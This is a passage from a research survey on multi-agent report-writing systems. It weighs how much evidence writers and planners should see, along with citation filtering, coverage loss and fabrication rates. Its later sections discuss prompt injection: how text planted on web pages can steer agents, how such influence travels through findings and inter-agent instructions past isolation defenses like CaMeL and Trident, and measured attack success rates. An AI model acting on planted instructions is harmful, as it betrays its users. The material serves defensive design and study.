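Once the filter deletes a citation, the reader sees a statement with no source, whether the citation was right or wrong. If it was wrong, its absence may make the reader cautious, whereas keeping it could have given false confidence. But if the citation was correct, the filter has removed the reader's only way to check a true sentence.

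Software could delete the whole sentence instead, which would remove some invented claims but also some true ones. VeriTrace logs every deletion, so a person or a checking agent could review each affected sentence.

### What selection costs in coverage

Each time an agent chooses what to pass on, some relevant facts are likely to be lost. If the pages contain 1,000 relevant facts and three agents in turn each keep 90% of what they receive, 729 facts remain.

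| Step | Facts left |
|---|---|
| The reader agent records facts from the pages | 900 |
| The outline planner assigns them to sections | 810 |
| The section planner binds them to claims | 729 |
| The writer recovers half of the 81 facts that binding dropped | about 770 |

Without the last step, 72.9% of the facts survive. With it, the share is

0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.7695,

or 77.0%. Even a writer that recovered everything lost in binding would reach only 81%, because it can't recover what the reader agent or the outline planner left out. More steps make the loss worse: five selections that each keep 90% leave 59%.

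The writer could recover those facts only if it saw all the evidence available to its section, including records that the planner did not bind. The filter would also have to accept citations of that evidence, or the recovered facts would appear without sources. Widening B in this way weakens the guarantee, because the writer then has more permitted citation numbers that it could attach to the wrong sentence.

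The arithmetic treats all facts as equally valuable and equally likely to disappear. Agents probably drop minor facts more often, which would make the 27% loss less serious. But they may also drop facts that few sources mention. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages that research agents had retrieved. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An important fact that only one operator reports could be lost this way.

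Those high rates also show that agents leave out a lot of relevant material even when nobody hides it. The 72.9% should therefore be compared with the share of facts that a writer with a full view would use, not with a perfect score. If a writer with a full view received all 900 recorded facts and used 80% of them, its report would contain 720. A restricted writer that used all 729 of its facts would do slightly better. The effect of restriction on coverage depends on how fully writers use short and long inputs, which only experiments can settle.

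### Why binding should limit scope creep

Restricting what a writer sees should work better against scope creep than against fabrication, because a writer needs off-topic material to stray from its assignment. If the chapter on winter reliability comes with quotes about range, heating and breakdowns, the writer has little to draw on about purchase subsidies except what the model learned in training. It also has no subsidy source to cite, so a digression would be easy to spot. A list of planned claims narrows the task further.

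Restricting what a writer sees won't prevent all repetition between sections. A quote of several sentences about the buses' winter range may also mention their price, which another section covers. The writer can also repeat a neighbouring section's points from the earlier text it sees.

The larger weakness is that binding keeps a section within the outline even when the outline strays from the user's question. Suppose the council asked only about running costs and winter reliability, but the planner gives its report a section called "Purchase costs and subsidies". Another planner binds the subsidy records to that section, and the writer uses them accurately. Every citation is in B and the section matches its heading, but it doesn't address what the council asked.

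Research agents sometimes lose track of what users ask for while planning. Zhan and colleagues split each request into separate requirements and checked whether the agents' plans addressed them. OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of the requirements, and Salesforce's neglected 28%. An agent that overlooks the word "only" in the council's request could produce an outline that is too broad, and the later agents would follow it.

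VeriTrace has conflicting instructions about scope. Zhao and colleagues tell the search planner to pursue important discoveries the user did not anticipate. In the run on how the wealthiest governments invest, this led to an extra search for rankings of governments' fiscal health. That search may have helped decide which governments count as wealthy, but the same instruction could cause a report on running costs to drift into discussing subsidies.

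The outline planner, on the other hand, must create one section for each major aspect of the request and record which aspect each section answers. The same model proposes and labels the sections, so it could justify the subsidy section by labelling it "costs". The council could read the headings before any writing starts and strike out the one on subsidies.

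## Experiments on how much evidence a writer should see

The closest direct test of limiting the evidence a writer sees comes from WebWeaver, whose writer fetches only the evidence that the outline lists for the section it is writing. Li and colleagues compared it with a "brute-force" writer that received the whole evidence store, about 67,000 tokens per task. Both wrote their reports in several steps and ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

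| Measure | Test | Whole store | Section's evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | DeepResearch Bench | 86.73 | 93.37 |
| Insight | DeepResearch Bench | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability | DeepResearch Bench | 43.82 | 49.79 |
| Support | DeepResearchGym | 90.95 | 98.73 |

DeepResearchGym is a separate set of 100 questions. A judge model scores each report on several qualities, including how well it supports its claims.

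These are large differences for two writers that use the same model. The share of cited statements that failed the check fell by half, from 13.3% to 6.6%. On the RACE scale, the change in insight means a rise from roughly 75% of the reference report's rating to about 100%. But none of the four measures directly counts fabrications or scope creep.

### What else differed between the two writers

WebWeaver's writer had a shorter input, but it also went through a separate thinking step before each section, in which it reviewed the earlier sections, picked out the best evidence and planned the order of its points. Li and colleagues mention no such step for the brute-force writer. This planning could improve insight and readability however much evidence the writer sees.

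They also don't say whether the brute-force writer received the outline with its evidence numbers. If it didn't, it had to work out which records belonged in each section, so the comparison measures the value of binding as well as the value of hiding the other records.

WebWeaver's writer had also produced more text than the brute-force writer by the sixth writing step, and its finished reports were substantially longer. Extra length could raise a judge's ratings for insight, but it wouldn't by itself raise the share of citations that are correct. WebWeaver's writer had probably also received more tuning, because it was the team's finished system and the brute-force writer was a baseline set up for comparison.

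Another experiment suggests that writing one section at a time can account for much of the gain in quality. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent fills a folder with web pages and notes, and a second agent, which may open any file, writes from them. When the second agent wrote the whole report in one go instead of section by section, its overall RACE score fell from 52.76 to 47.63, insight fell by 8.80 points and readability by 4.80. WebWeaver's gains in insight and readability were 7.30 and 5.97.

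Zhu and colleagues ran the ablations in that experiment on 10 randomly chosen tasks, but the scores they list for the full system are identical to its scores on all 100, so part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. The section-by-section writer also checked each section against a list of requirements, which may explain some of the gap too. It could open any file, but it opened files as it needed them, so it may still have worked from a short input.

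Citations may improve for a different reason than insight and readability do. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from web pages instead of another agent's notes, citation precision rose but the RACE score barely changed, from 52.6 to 52.4. Working on one section at a time may have improved the insight and readability of WebWeaver's reports, while having the right evidence available may have improved their citations.

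Writing by section doesn't prevent fabrication on its own. MS-Agent's reporter agent writes one chapter at a time, and Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 61.6% of the sentences they sampled from it. Hallucinations made up 78% of those mistakes, so nearly half of the sampled sentences contained something that the agent's input did not fully support. The reporter runs on GPT-5 mini, a small model, which probably explains much of the high error rate. WebWeaver's citation accuracy was also only 25% when it ran on a small model.

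A cleaner test would give two writers the same outline, evidence numbers, thinking step and sequence of sections, but let only one of them see the unlisted records. A third writer could see every record but be told to use only the listed ones. Comparing the three writers' errors would show whether software needs to remove the unlisted records or whether a clear assignment is enough.

### Assigned papers in DeepSurvey

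*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a design closer to VeriTrace's. The system, which writes surveys of scientific literature, drafts an outline and assigns papers to each section before writing. The agent that writes a subsection receives notes on its assigned papers, about 8 of the 68 in an average survey, along with some analysis comparing papers. After each paragraph, a checking step compares the citations with the assigned papers and has the agent try again if it finds an error.

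In one ablation, Yang and colleagues removed the outline-driven writing and the citation checks together, so the model wrote directly from the search results.

| Measure | Full system | Without outline-driven writing and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Content score out of 10 | 8.34 | 7.15 |
| Citation recall | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| Citation precision | 56.9% | 50.9% |
| Valid citations | 99.6% | 61.0% |

A citation counted as valid if software could read it and match it to a real paper. Without the writing module, 39% of citations failed this test. Some were probably invented, but others may have had formatting errors. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues found that citing papers by title instead of number gave a substantially higher share of valid citations, so citation format affects this measure even when the evidence stays the same.

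The drops in recall and precision are much weaker evidence. The full system's scores on both measures typically varied by about 5 percentage points from run to run, so drops of 3.7 and 6.0 points could be largely chance. But Yang and colleagues appear to have left invalid citations out of both measures and, if so, the drops understate the harm.

We can't tell how much of the gain in valid citations came from limiting the writer's evidence. A step that rejects any paper outside the assigned list would remove most invented references even if the writer could see all 68 papers. Whether the citations support the text also seems to depend more on finding the right papers than on controlling the writer. When Yang and colleagues replaced the system's search with a lookup in a fixed database, recall fell to 44.7% and precision to 40.6%.

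### Questions about things that are not in the documents

WebWeaver and DeepSurvey tested whole writing processes. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran a much larger experiment on one mistake a writer might make, inventing an answer when the documents contain none. Roig put questions to 35 open-weight models, using 172 billion tokens in total.

The documents were made with a method from an earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). Software first fills a database with invented people, companies and facts, then uses templates to turn the records into documents such as leases. Because the database contains every fact, software can mark the answers without a judge model. Some questions ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. Others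 ask for a detail that one document leaves out.

Roig ran each model at four temperature settings, which control how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and reported its lowest fabrication rate at each input length. At 32,000 tokens, 7 of the 35 models had a rate below 10%. At 128,000 tokens, 5 of 26 did, and at 200,000 tokens, none of 11 did. Here are seven of the models:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
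|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not run |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not run |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35% | 28.33% | not run |

The drop from seven models to none makes the effect of length look more uniform than it was. Only two of the seven best models, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6, ran at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next exceeded 10% by only a quarter of a point, while GLM 4.6 did far worse. GLM 4.5 scored 3.19% at 128,000 tokens and might have stayed below 10% at 200,000.

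Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Some of them may have become worse at answering in general. Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy, for example, fell from 54% to 44% over that range. GLM 4.7 also lost a little overall accuracy, but its fabrication rate fell by more than a third before rising steeply at 200,000 tokens. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they did at 32,000.

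WebWeaver's average store falls between the two shorter lengths, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Going from the first to the second raised the median model's fabrication rate by only about 4 percentage points. At 32,000 tokens, fabrication rates ranged from 1% to 78% across models, so someone building a report writer would usually gain more from choosing a better model than from shortening its input.

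Report writing differs from this test in several ways. A report writer can usually leave out a fact it lacks, whereas the model in Roig's test is asked for it directly. The companies in the test are invented, so the model can't know the right answer from training, but a report writer sometimes can. The longer inputs also contained more documents of the same kinds, so the amount of similar text grew with length. The closest match in a report is a planned claim that the writer's quotes don't support. If the council's plan includes a sentence on heating failures and no quote mentions heating, the writer has to leave the sentence out or make something up.

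### When the writer has too little evidence

A restricted view can make such gaps more common, because the writer can't recover a record that the planner failed to bind. Even with a short input, the writer may invent an answer instead of admitting the gap. In Roig's test, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the questions at 32,000 tokens, even at its best temperature setting. A model that uses evidence well may still invent answers when the evidence is missing. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when a single document contained the answer, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had none.

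Suppose a writer has g gaps in its evidence and invents something for a share f of them. The expected number of inventions is

g × f.

A restricted view should lower f but may raise g. With GLM 4.5, cutting the input from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowers f from 3.19% to 1.19%, so the restriction reduces inventions unless it makes gaps 2.7 times as common. With MiniMax M2, f falls only from 7.22% to 6.55%, and 10% more gaps would cancel the benefit. These figures are only a rough guide, because a section writer's quotes might come to only a few thousand tokens, and Roig did not test inputs that short.

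*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026) directly measures what a narrow view can miss, using a system built to find out which hospitals use which software products. The system must support every fact with an exact quote from a web page. When a quote doesn't name both the hospital and the product, one agent reads the whole page and decides whether the page supports the claim. Five more model calls then vote on the claim, seeing at most 6,000 characters around the quote, plus the first agent's reasons and one sentence of proof.

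The voters rejected 594 claims that the whole-page reader had confirmed, and 391 of those claims were correct. The evidence often lay outside the excerpt, for instance in a "Trusted by" heading above a row of logos. But the narrow view also caught 203 errors. If the whole-page reader could have overruled the voters, the system would have kept 79% of the correct claims instead of 71%, while the share of kept claims that were correct would have fallen from 94% to 90%. (A model drafted the answer key behind these figures, and a second model checked it.)

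On a smaller set of 266 pages, adding the whole-page reader raised the share of correct claims that the system kept from 36% to 81%, and the share of kept claims that were correct from 89% to 93%. But the whole-page reader accepted more true claims when it did not see the original quote (162 of 176) than when it did (141). Duran and colleagues think that a weak quote biases the reader towards rejecting the claim.

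These agents judged claims rather than writing reports, but their failures resemble the example of a quote in which costs fell "there" and the region isn't named. In both cases the missing words are on a page the system has already chosen. Software could therefore give a section writer the full text around each bound quote, perhaps the whole page, while still withholding the pages bound to other sections. This would make the input longer without adding many unrelated sources.

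### Length and competing evidence

How much a restriction helps also depends on what it removes. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. When the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, four of the models stayed at 97% to 100% accuracy, one of them even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences about secret codes, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

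Almost all the loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when the similar sentences were about other things, such as the code of another place. It fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one sentence gave a different code for the river.

But nothing in the text marked 4821 as the right code. A model that saw one rival code and guessed between the two would be right half the time, so the drop may be due more to the ambiguous question than to distraction. Liu recommends resolving conflicting statements before they reach the model. That makes sense for duplicates and outdated figures, but when two operators disagree about winter range, the council should hear about both results.

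A longer input can also lower accuracy even when the added text contains no competing facts. When Liu added blank space to multiple-choice exam questions, one model's score fell from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens. Ordinary unrelated text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters in the retrieval tests, far fewer than the models that research systems normally use, so neither result applies directly to a report writer.

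*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why similar text interferes. A model weighs each piece of its input by how well it matches the information needed. With more near-matches, the best of them is likely to score higher, so the true evidence has to stand out more clearly. In the paper's experiments, filtering the input could help the model use its evidence, but the net benefit depended on whether the filter kept the needed evidence.

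A simple calculation shows how good the filter has to be. Let a be the chance that a writer uses a needed fact correctly when it sees the whole store, and b the chance when it has a short input that contains the fact. If the filter lets the needed record through with probability r, filtering helps when

r × b > a.

If a is 80% and b is 90%, filtering helps only if the planner passes on the right record more than 89% of the time. As models get better at using long inputs, a moves closer to b, and the planner has to be almost perfect for filtering to help.

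### Do current models still have trouble with long inputs?

Li and colleagues ran the WebWeaver comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, at a time when leading models clearly performed worse on long inputs. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, and found that their performance became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks such as repeating words. A newer model may therefore show a smaller gain than WebWeaver reported.

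Some 2026 models still lose accuracy on long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, all three were less accurate beyond 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. The longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

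In a second test in the same paper, which controlled the position of the evidence, all three models answered least accurately when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the input. WebWeaver's writer fetches its evidence just before using it, so the relevant quotes sit near the end of the input. The brute-force writer's evidence could be anywhere in the store. Moving the bound quotes to the end of a full store might therefore bring some of the benefit of restriction without hiding anything from the writer.

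VeriTrace can run on DeepSeek-V4. The quotes in its traced run added up to well over the length at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost accuracy, so there is still a reason to keep the writer's input short with that model.

There is less evidence for the strongest closed models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests how well models reason over long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest for completeness, at 64.8%. These scores show that combining facts from many documents is still hard for very capable models, but the difficulty could come from the medicine or the reasoning as much as from the length of the records. Testing the same models on only the relevant pages of each case would show how much the rest of the record lowers their accuracy.

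## Experiments on what planners should see

A planner can limit a report more than a writer can, because the writer can't use a source that nobody searched for or write a section that isn't in the outline. Builders disagree about how much planners should see. RhinoInsight's planner writes its first outline from the user's question alone, while VeriTrace's planners work from findings. In some systems, such as LongCat-DeepResearch, the planner reads sources before it writes an outline.

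Even if a planner does better with findings than with no research results, it might do better still with source text. Experiments on report writing mostly compare different ways of using findings or short notes. The only tests that come close to comparing all three conditions concern security, and they use office tasks instead of reports.

No published experiment seems to compare a planner that reads findings with an otherwise identical planner that reads the quotes behind them. Neither VeriTrace nor WebWeaver includes this comparison. A fairly simple test would give both planners the same evidence store and have a judge count how many of each planner's planned claims the quotes support. The planner that read quotes would need a longer input. In an average WebWeaver run, the stored evidence is about four and a half times as long as the summaries.

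### Outlines that change as findings arrive

WebWeaver's planner alternates between searching and revising its outline until it judges the outline complete. On DeepResearch Bench, it averaged about 16 search steps and two rounds of outline revision per task. To measure the effect of these revisions, Li and colleagues selected the tasks with three rounds and used the same writing method to turn each round's outline into a report.

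| Measure | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the report, DeepResearch Bench | 48.85 | 50.82 |
| Insight of the report, DeepResearch Bench | 46.33 | 48.35 |
| Quality of the outline, DeepResearch Bench | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| Quality of the outline, DeepResearchGym | 77.2 | 88.2 |

On the RACE scale, comprehensiveness rose from about 96% of the reference report's rating to 103%, and insight rose from 86% to 94%. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the outlines separately. The largest reported gain in those ratings was for how well the evidence supported the planned sections, where the score rose from 51.2 to 73.6 on DeepResearchGym. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the planner had collected more evidence by the third round.

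Each round gave the planner both more findings and another attempt at the outline. Li and colleagues did not test a planner that revised its outline twice without searching again, which might have made some of the same progress. Even after three rounds, the selected tasks scored below WebWeaver's averages for the whole benchmark, which were 51.45 for comprehensiveness and 50.02 for insight. The selected tasks were probably harder than usual, so revision may help less on tasks where the planner is satisfied sooner.

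Li and colleagues argue that an outline written before any search depends on the model's outdated knowledge, and that an outline fixed after one broad search leaves out whatever that search missed. The experiment supports the second point better than the first, because even the earliest outlines seem to have drawn on some search results. It also doesn't show whether a planner can work from findings alone, because WebWeaver's planner may have seen the extracted evidence too.

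### Detailed notes and abstracts

*Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar approach on surveys of computer science research. Its system, IterSurvey, starts with an empty outline. A model turns each paper into a "paper card" of notes on its contributions, methods and findings. The planner reads the cards in small batches and proposes a revised outline after each one. When it has used all the cards, it suggests new search terms, and it continues until it has consulted 1,000 to 1,200 papers.

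Software accepts a revised outline only if it is similar enough to the previous one. This keeps the outline stable but could block a necessary overhaul, such as VeriTrace's switch from themes to individual investors in query 53.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of IterSurvey one at a time and tested each version on five topics. Judge models scored coverage and structure out of 5.

| Version | Coverage | Structure | Citation precision | Citation recall |
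|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot outline | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Step-by-step outline, using abstracts | 4.46 | 4.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Step-by-step outline, using paper cards | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| The same, with review and revision of the draft | 4.73 | 4.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The one-shot version divides the papers into groups, writes an outline for each group and merges the outlines. The comparison tests whether the planner should extend one outline as it reads or software should merge several. Both planners work from material about the papers, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a planner has no research results.

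Step-by-step outlining raised coverage by 0.46 and structure by 0.33, but scores within each version varied by roughly 0.5 around their average. If that is a standard deviation over the five topics, and we treat the versions as independent samples, the gain in coverage is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The rise in recall from 0.59 to 0.71 with paper cards is a little less likely to be chance, at about 2.2 standard errors. But recall had fallen from 0.67 when Zhang and colleagues introduced step-by-step outlining, so most of the rise only made up for that loss.

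A paper card, which is a model's account of a paper, covers more of the paper than the abstract does. That extra detail could explain the gain, so the gain doesn't establish that planners do better with findings than with source text such as abstracts. A fair test would compare each card with the passages it summarises.

Both the planner and the writer receive the cards. Citation recall depends on the sentences in the finished survey, so most of the gain may come from giving the cards to the writer. Coverage and structure, which depend more directly on the outline, rose by only 0.14 and 0.07 when cards replaced abstracts.

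### Keeping planted instructions away from the planner

Security is another reason to keep source text from a planner. A web page can contain planted instructions, and a language model that reads the page may follow them as if they came from the user, which is called prompt injection. Models have no fully reliable way to separate instructions from the material they are working on, so some designers never let the agent that chooses the actions read untrusted material.

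In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses actions, while a quarantined model reads outside text but cannot act. Ordinary software passes material between them. If the user wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it and the software stores it under a label such as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the software to display $VAR2 without seeing the summary itself.

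Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model report a choice from a fixed list of categories, because software can check that the answer is on the list. A free-text summary must stay hidden from the privileged model. He called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use.

It also let the quarantined model supply the wrong value for an action that the privileged model had legitimately planned, such as the wrong address for an email. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL system deals with this. CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program before any outside data arrives. While the program runs, software tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before each action. The system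 might send an email to a known address automatically but ask the user about an unknown one.

Suppose a planner of this kind writes a program for the council's report that searches bus operators' websites, asks a reader agent whether each page gives a winter range, and stores the answers. A page can influence the stored answers and which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. This also means that if the pages show that heating is the main cause of the lost range, the planner can't add a search on heating unless it anticipated that possibility.

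*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. One of the paper's six patterns resembles the way research systems read web pages. A separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as a number or a yes or no, and another agent combines the answers. Because the models work separately, one document can't influence how the system reads another.

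Later designs try to give the planner more information without letting it read untrusted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that sees only the trusted parts of a web page. To learn about the rest, it must ask an isolated model questions whose answers have a restricted type. The agent can filter a shop's catalogue for pink shirts without the hidden parts, but it needs information from them to compare customer reviews. A research planner nearly always needs such information, because almost all of what it looks for comes from pages that strangers wrote.

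*Trident* (2026) puts a number on how much a planner learns from untrusted text. Its planner can ask a reading model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. If a question has k possible answers, software charges

log₂ k

bits to a budget. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers costs about 1.58. A second budget covers signals such as whether an action succeeded. If the two budgets total b bits, and all the trusted inputs and random choices stay the same, then outside text can lead the system into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. The planner can still revise its plan after each answer, which CaMeL's planner cannot do.

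### What isolation costs in completed tasks

The experiments in *Trident* come closest to comparing the three conditions. They cover AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel, and ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks. In 43 of the new tasks, part of the plan depends on what the agent reads. These are the shares of tasks that each system completed when nobody had planted any instructions:

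| System | What the planner sees | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | The text itself | 82.5% | 86.6% | about 86% |
| Trident | Answers from a fixed set | 68.0% | 79.4% | 60.7% |
| CaMeL | Nothing before it fixes the plan | 42.3% | 46.4% | 7.4% |

The less the planner sees, the fewer tasks the system completes, and the drop is much larger when the right plan depends on the material. In research it does, because what an agent finds in one search often determines what it should look for next.

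The systems also differ in ways unrelated to what the planner sees. CaMeL's data rules blocked an action in 574 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, although the action contained nothing planted, and the reading model failed to extract a value in another 377. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from its planner, completed 38.1% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its normal data rules and 84.5% when a user could approve blocked actions. On ReplanInject, however, the version with approvals let the planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs with the same model.

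Hiding text from the planner was rarely the obvious cause of Trident's failures. In 27 of 48 sampled failures, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the reading model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too early. Only one run failed because the planner needed hidden text. The restriction probably contributed to more failures than that, since a planner that could read the text might have chosen the right record more often.

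*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of fixed plans because its experiments ran CaMeL without security policies that could block actions. The experiments used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. Making every agent fix its plan in advance lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop averaged 13.4 points.

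Most of the failures occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the coordinating agent's program carried on as if it had the requested data. The same thing could happen when agents write a report. Suppose the council asks about January 2026 and the search agent returns figures for January 2025. A planner that reads the finding can notice the wrong year if the finding includes it, but a program written in advance will catch the error only if it checks the year.

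Planning ahead is harder still when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the whole program without seeing the screen, including instructions for whatever might appear. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. With this design, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, while some smaller open models improved by up to 19%.

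Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent. But when researchers adapted the released code for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while their own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that task completion collapses when CaMeL's policies are on. It presents a different system, Randori, with near-perfect security and no loss of performance, so a large loss may not be inevitable. Because the teams used different models and adaptations, none of these figures measures how much isolating a planner reduces performance in general.

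Isolation can also increase the number of completed tasks if planted instructions are common. With GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject, the ordinary agent completed only 20.2% of tasks when the material contained planted instructions, while *Trident* reports 54.2% for its own system. If p is the share of tasks with planted instructions, the two complete equally many when

86(1 − p) + 20.2p = 60.7(1 − p) + 54.2p,

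which gives p ≈ 0.43. Judged only by completed tasks, the restriction would be worthwhile if more than about 43% of tasks contained planted instructions. That share is far higher than most users are likely to meet, but the calculation leaves out the harm from a successful attack. One wrong payment may matter more than many unfinished tasks.

Stronger models lose less from planning in advance, but they also resist more planted instructions without added defenses. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, undefended GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempts, and attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases. The team warns that these attempts may have been too easy to resist, since more determined attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

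### How findings carry a page's influence

VeriTrace's planners don't have the same protection as the planners in these security designs, even though they never see quotes. They read findings, and a finding is free text from a model that has read the page. If planted text influences the reader agent, its effect can appear in the finding that the planner reads. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which deals with agents that operate computers, therefore treats everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted, however a system has processed it.

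Trident's measure shows how large this opening is. Suppose a finding has 20 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. It could carry up to

20 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 266 bits.

Most of those word sequences would be nonsense, so the real capacity is smaller. Even so, a typical ReplanInject run disclosed only 19 to 26 bits of answers to Trident's planner in total. VeriTrace's page ratings are closer to what Trident would allow. Five ratings from 1 to 5 carry at most 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6 bits per page. A planner could use these ratings to choose its next search, but not to work out what a section should claim.

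Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this kind of influence can pass between agents even when CaMeL protects each one. In their example, a coordinating agent had a quarantined model summarise some data, then included the summary in its instructions to another agent. The second agent treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it trusted material that the first agent had handled as untrusted. Giving each agent its own protection lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded used this route.

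They stopped those by separating instructions from data. One channel carries the instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool has returned. Another carries the data, which the receiving planner can pass on but not read. The extra separation lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

A report planner can't use this solution without changing its job. VeriTrace's section planner has to read the findings to decide what to claim, and its plan then becomes the writer's instructions. A page can therefore influence the writer through the finding and the plan, even if the writer never receives the quote from that page. Requiring exact quotes would not prevent this, because a reader agent could accurately quote text that was planted on the page.

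The designer can still restrict what the planner can do. A planner that can only request searches and write outlines might waste searches or distort the report, but it can't send an email or make a payment. If the system also holds confidential files, as RH-RAG does, the designer needs to keep their contents out of queries to outside search engines.

These measures don't ensure that the findings are true. *Trident* acknowledges that a false answer in the permitted form still reaches the planner, and that the system doesn't stop attacks that only produce a misleading summary. If the Aldby operator's page overstates the winter range, an isolated reader agent can faithfully report the wrong figure, and the planner will base a section on it unless another source contradicts it.

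## Checkers that do not see the draft, and checks made after writing

Another agent can check whether the sources support the sentences in the finished text, whatever the planner and the writer have seen. VeriTrace's citation filter compares only reference numbers, so it does not do this. Some designers hide the draft from the checker because a model that reads a confident answer tends to agree with it.

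Suppose the Aldby buses lose 35% of their range below minus ten according to the draft of the council's report, but about a quarter according to the operator's page. A checker that reads the draft sentence first may accept anything on the page that roughly matches it. A checker that receives only the page and the question "How much range do the buses lose below minus ten?" has to find the figure itself. Software or another agent then compares its answer with the draft.

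According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), model judges favour some answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Showing a checker only a question, and not the draft, also keeps it from favouring the draft for these reasons.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) compared checking with and without the draft in view. One model writes a draft, plans questions that test the draft's claims, answers the questions and then revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

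The experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. In the "joint" version, the model plans its questions and answers them in one pass, with the draft in its input. In the "two-step" version, it answers from a fresh input that contains only the questions. The "factored" version gives each question its own input, so the answers can't influence one another either.

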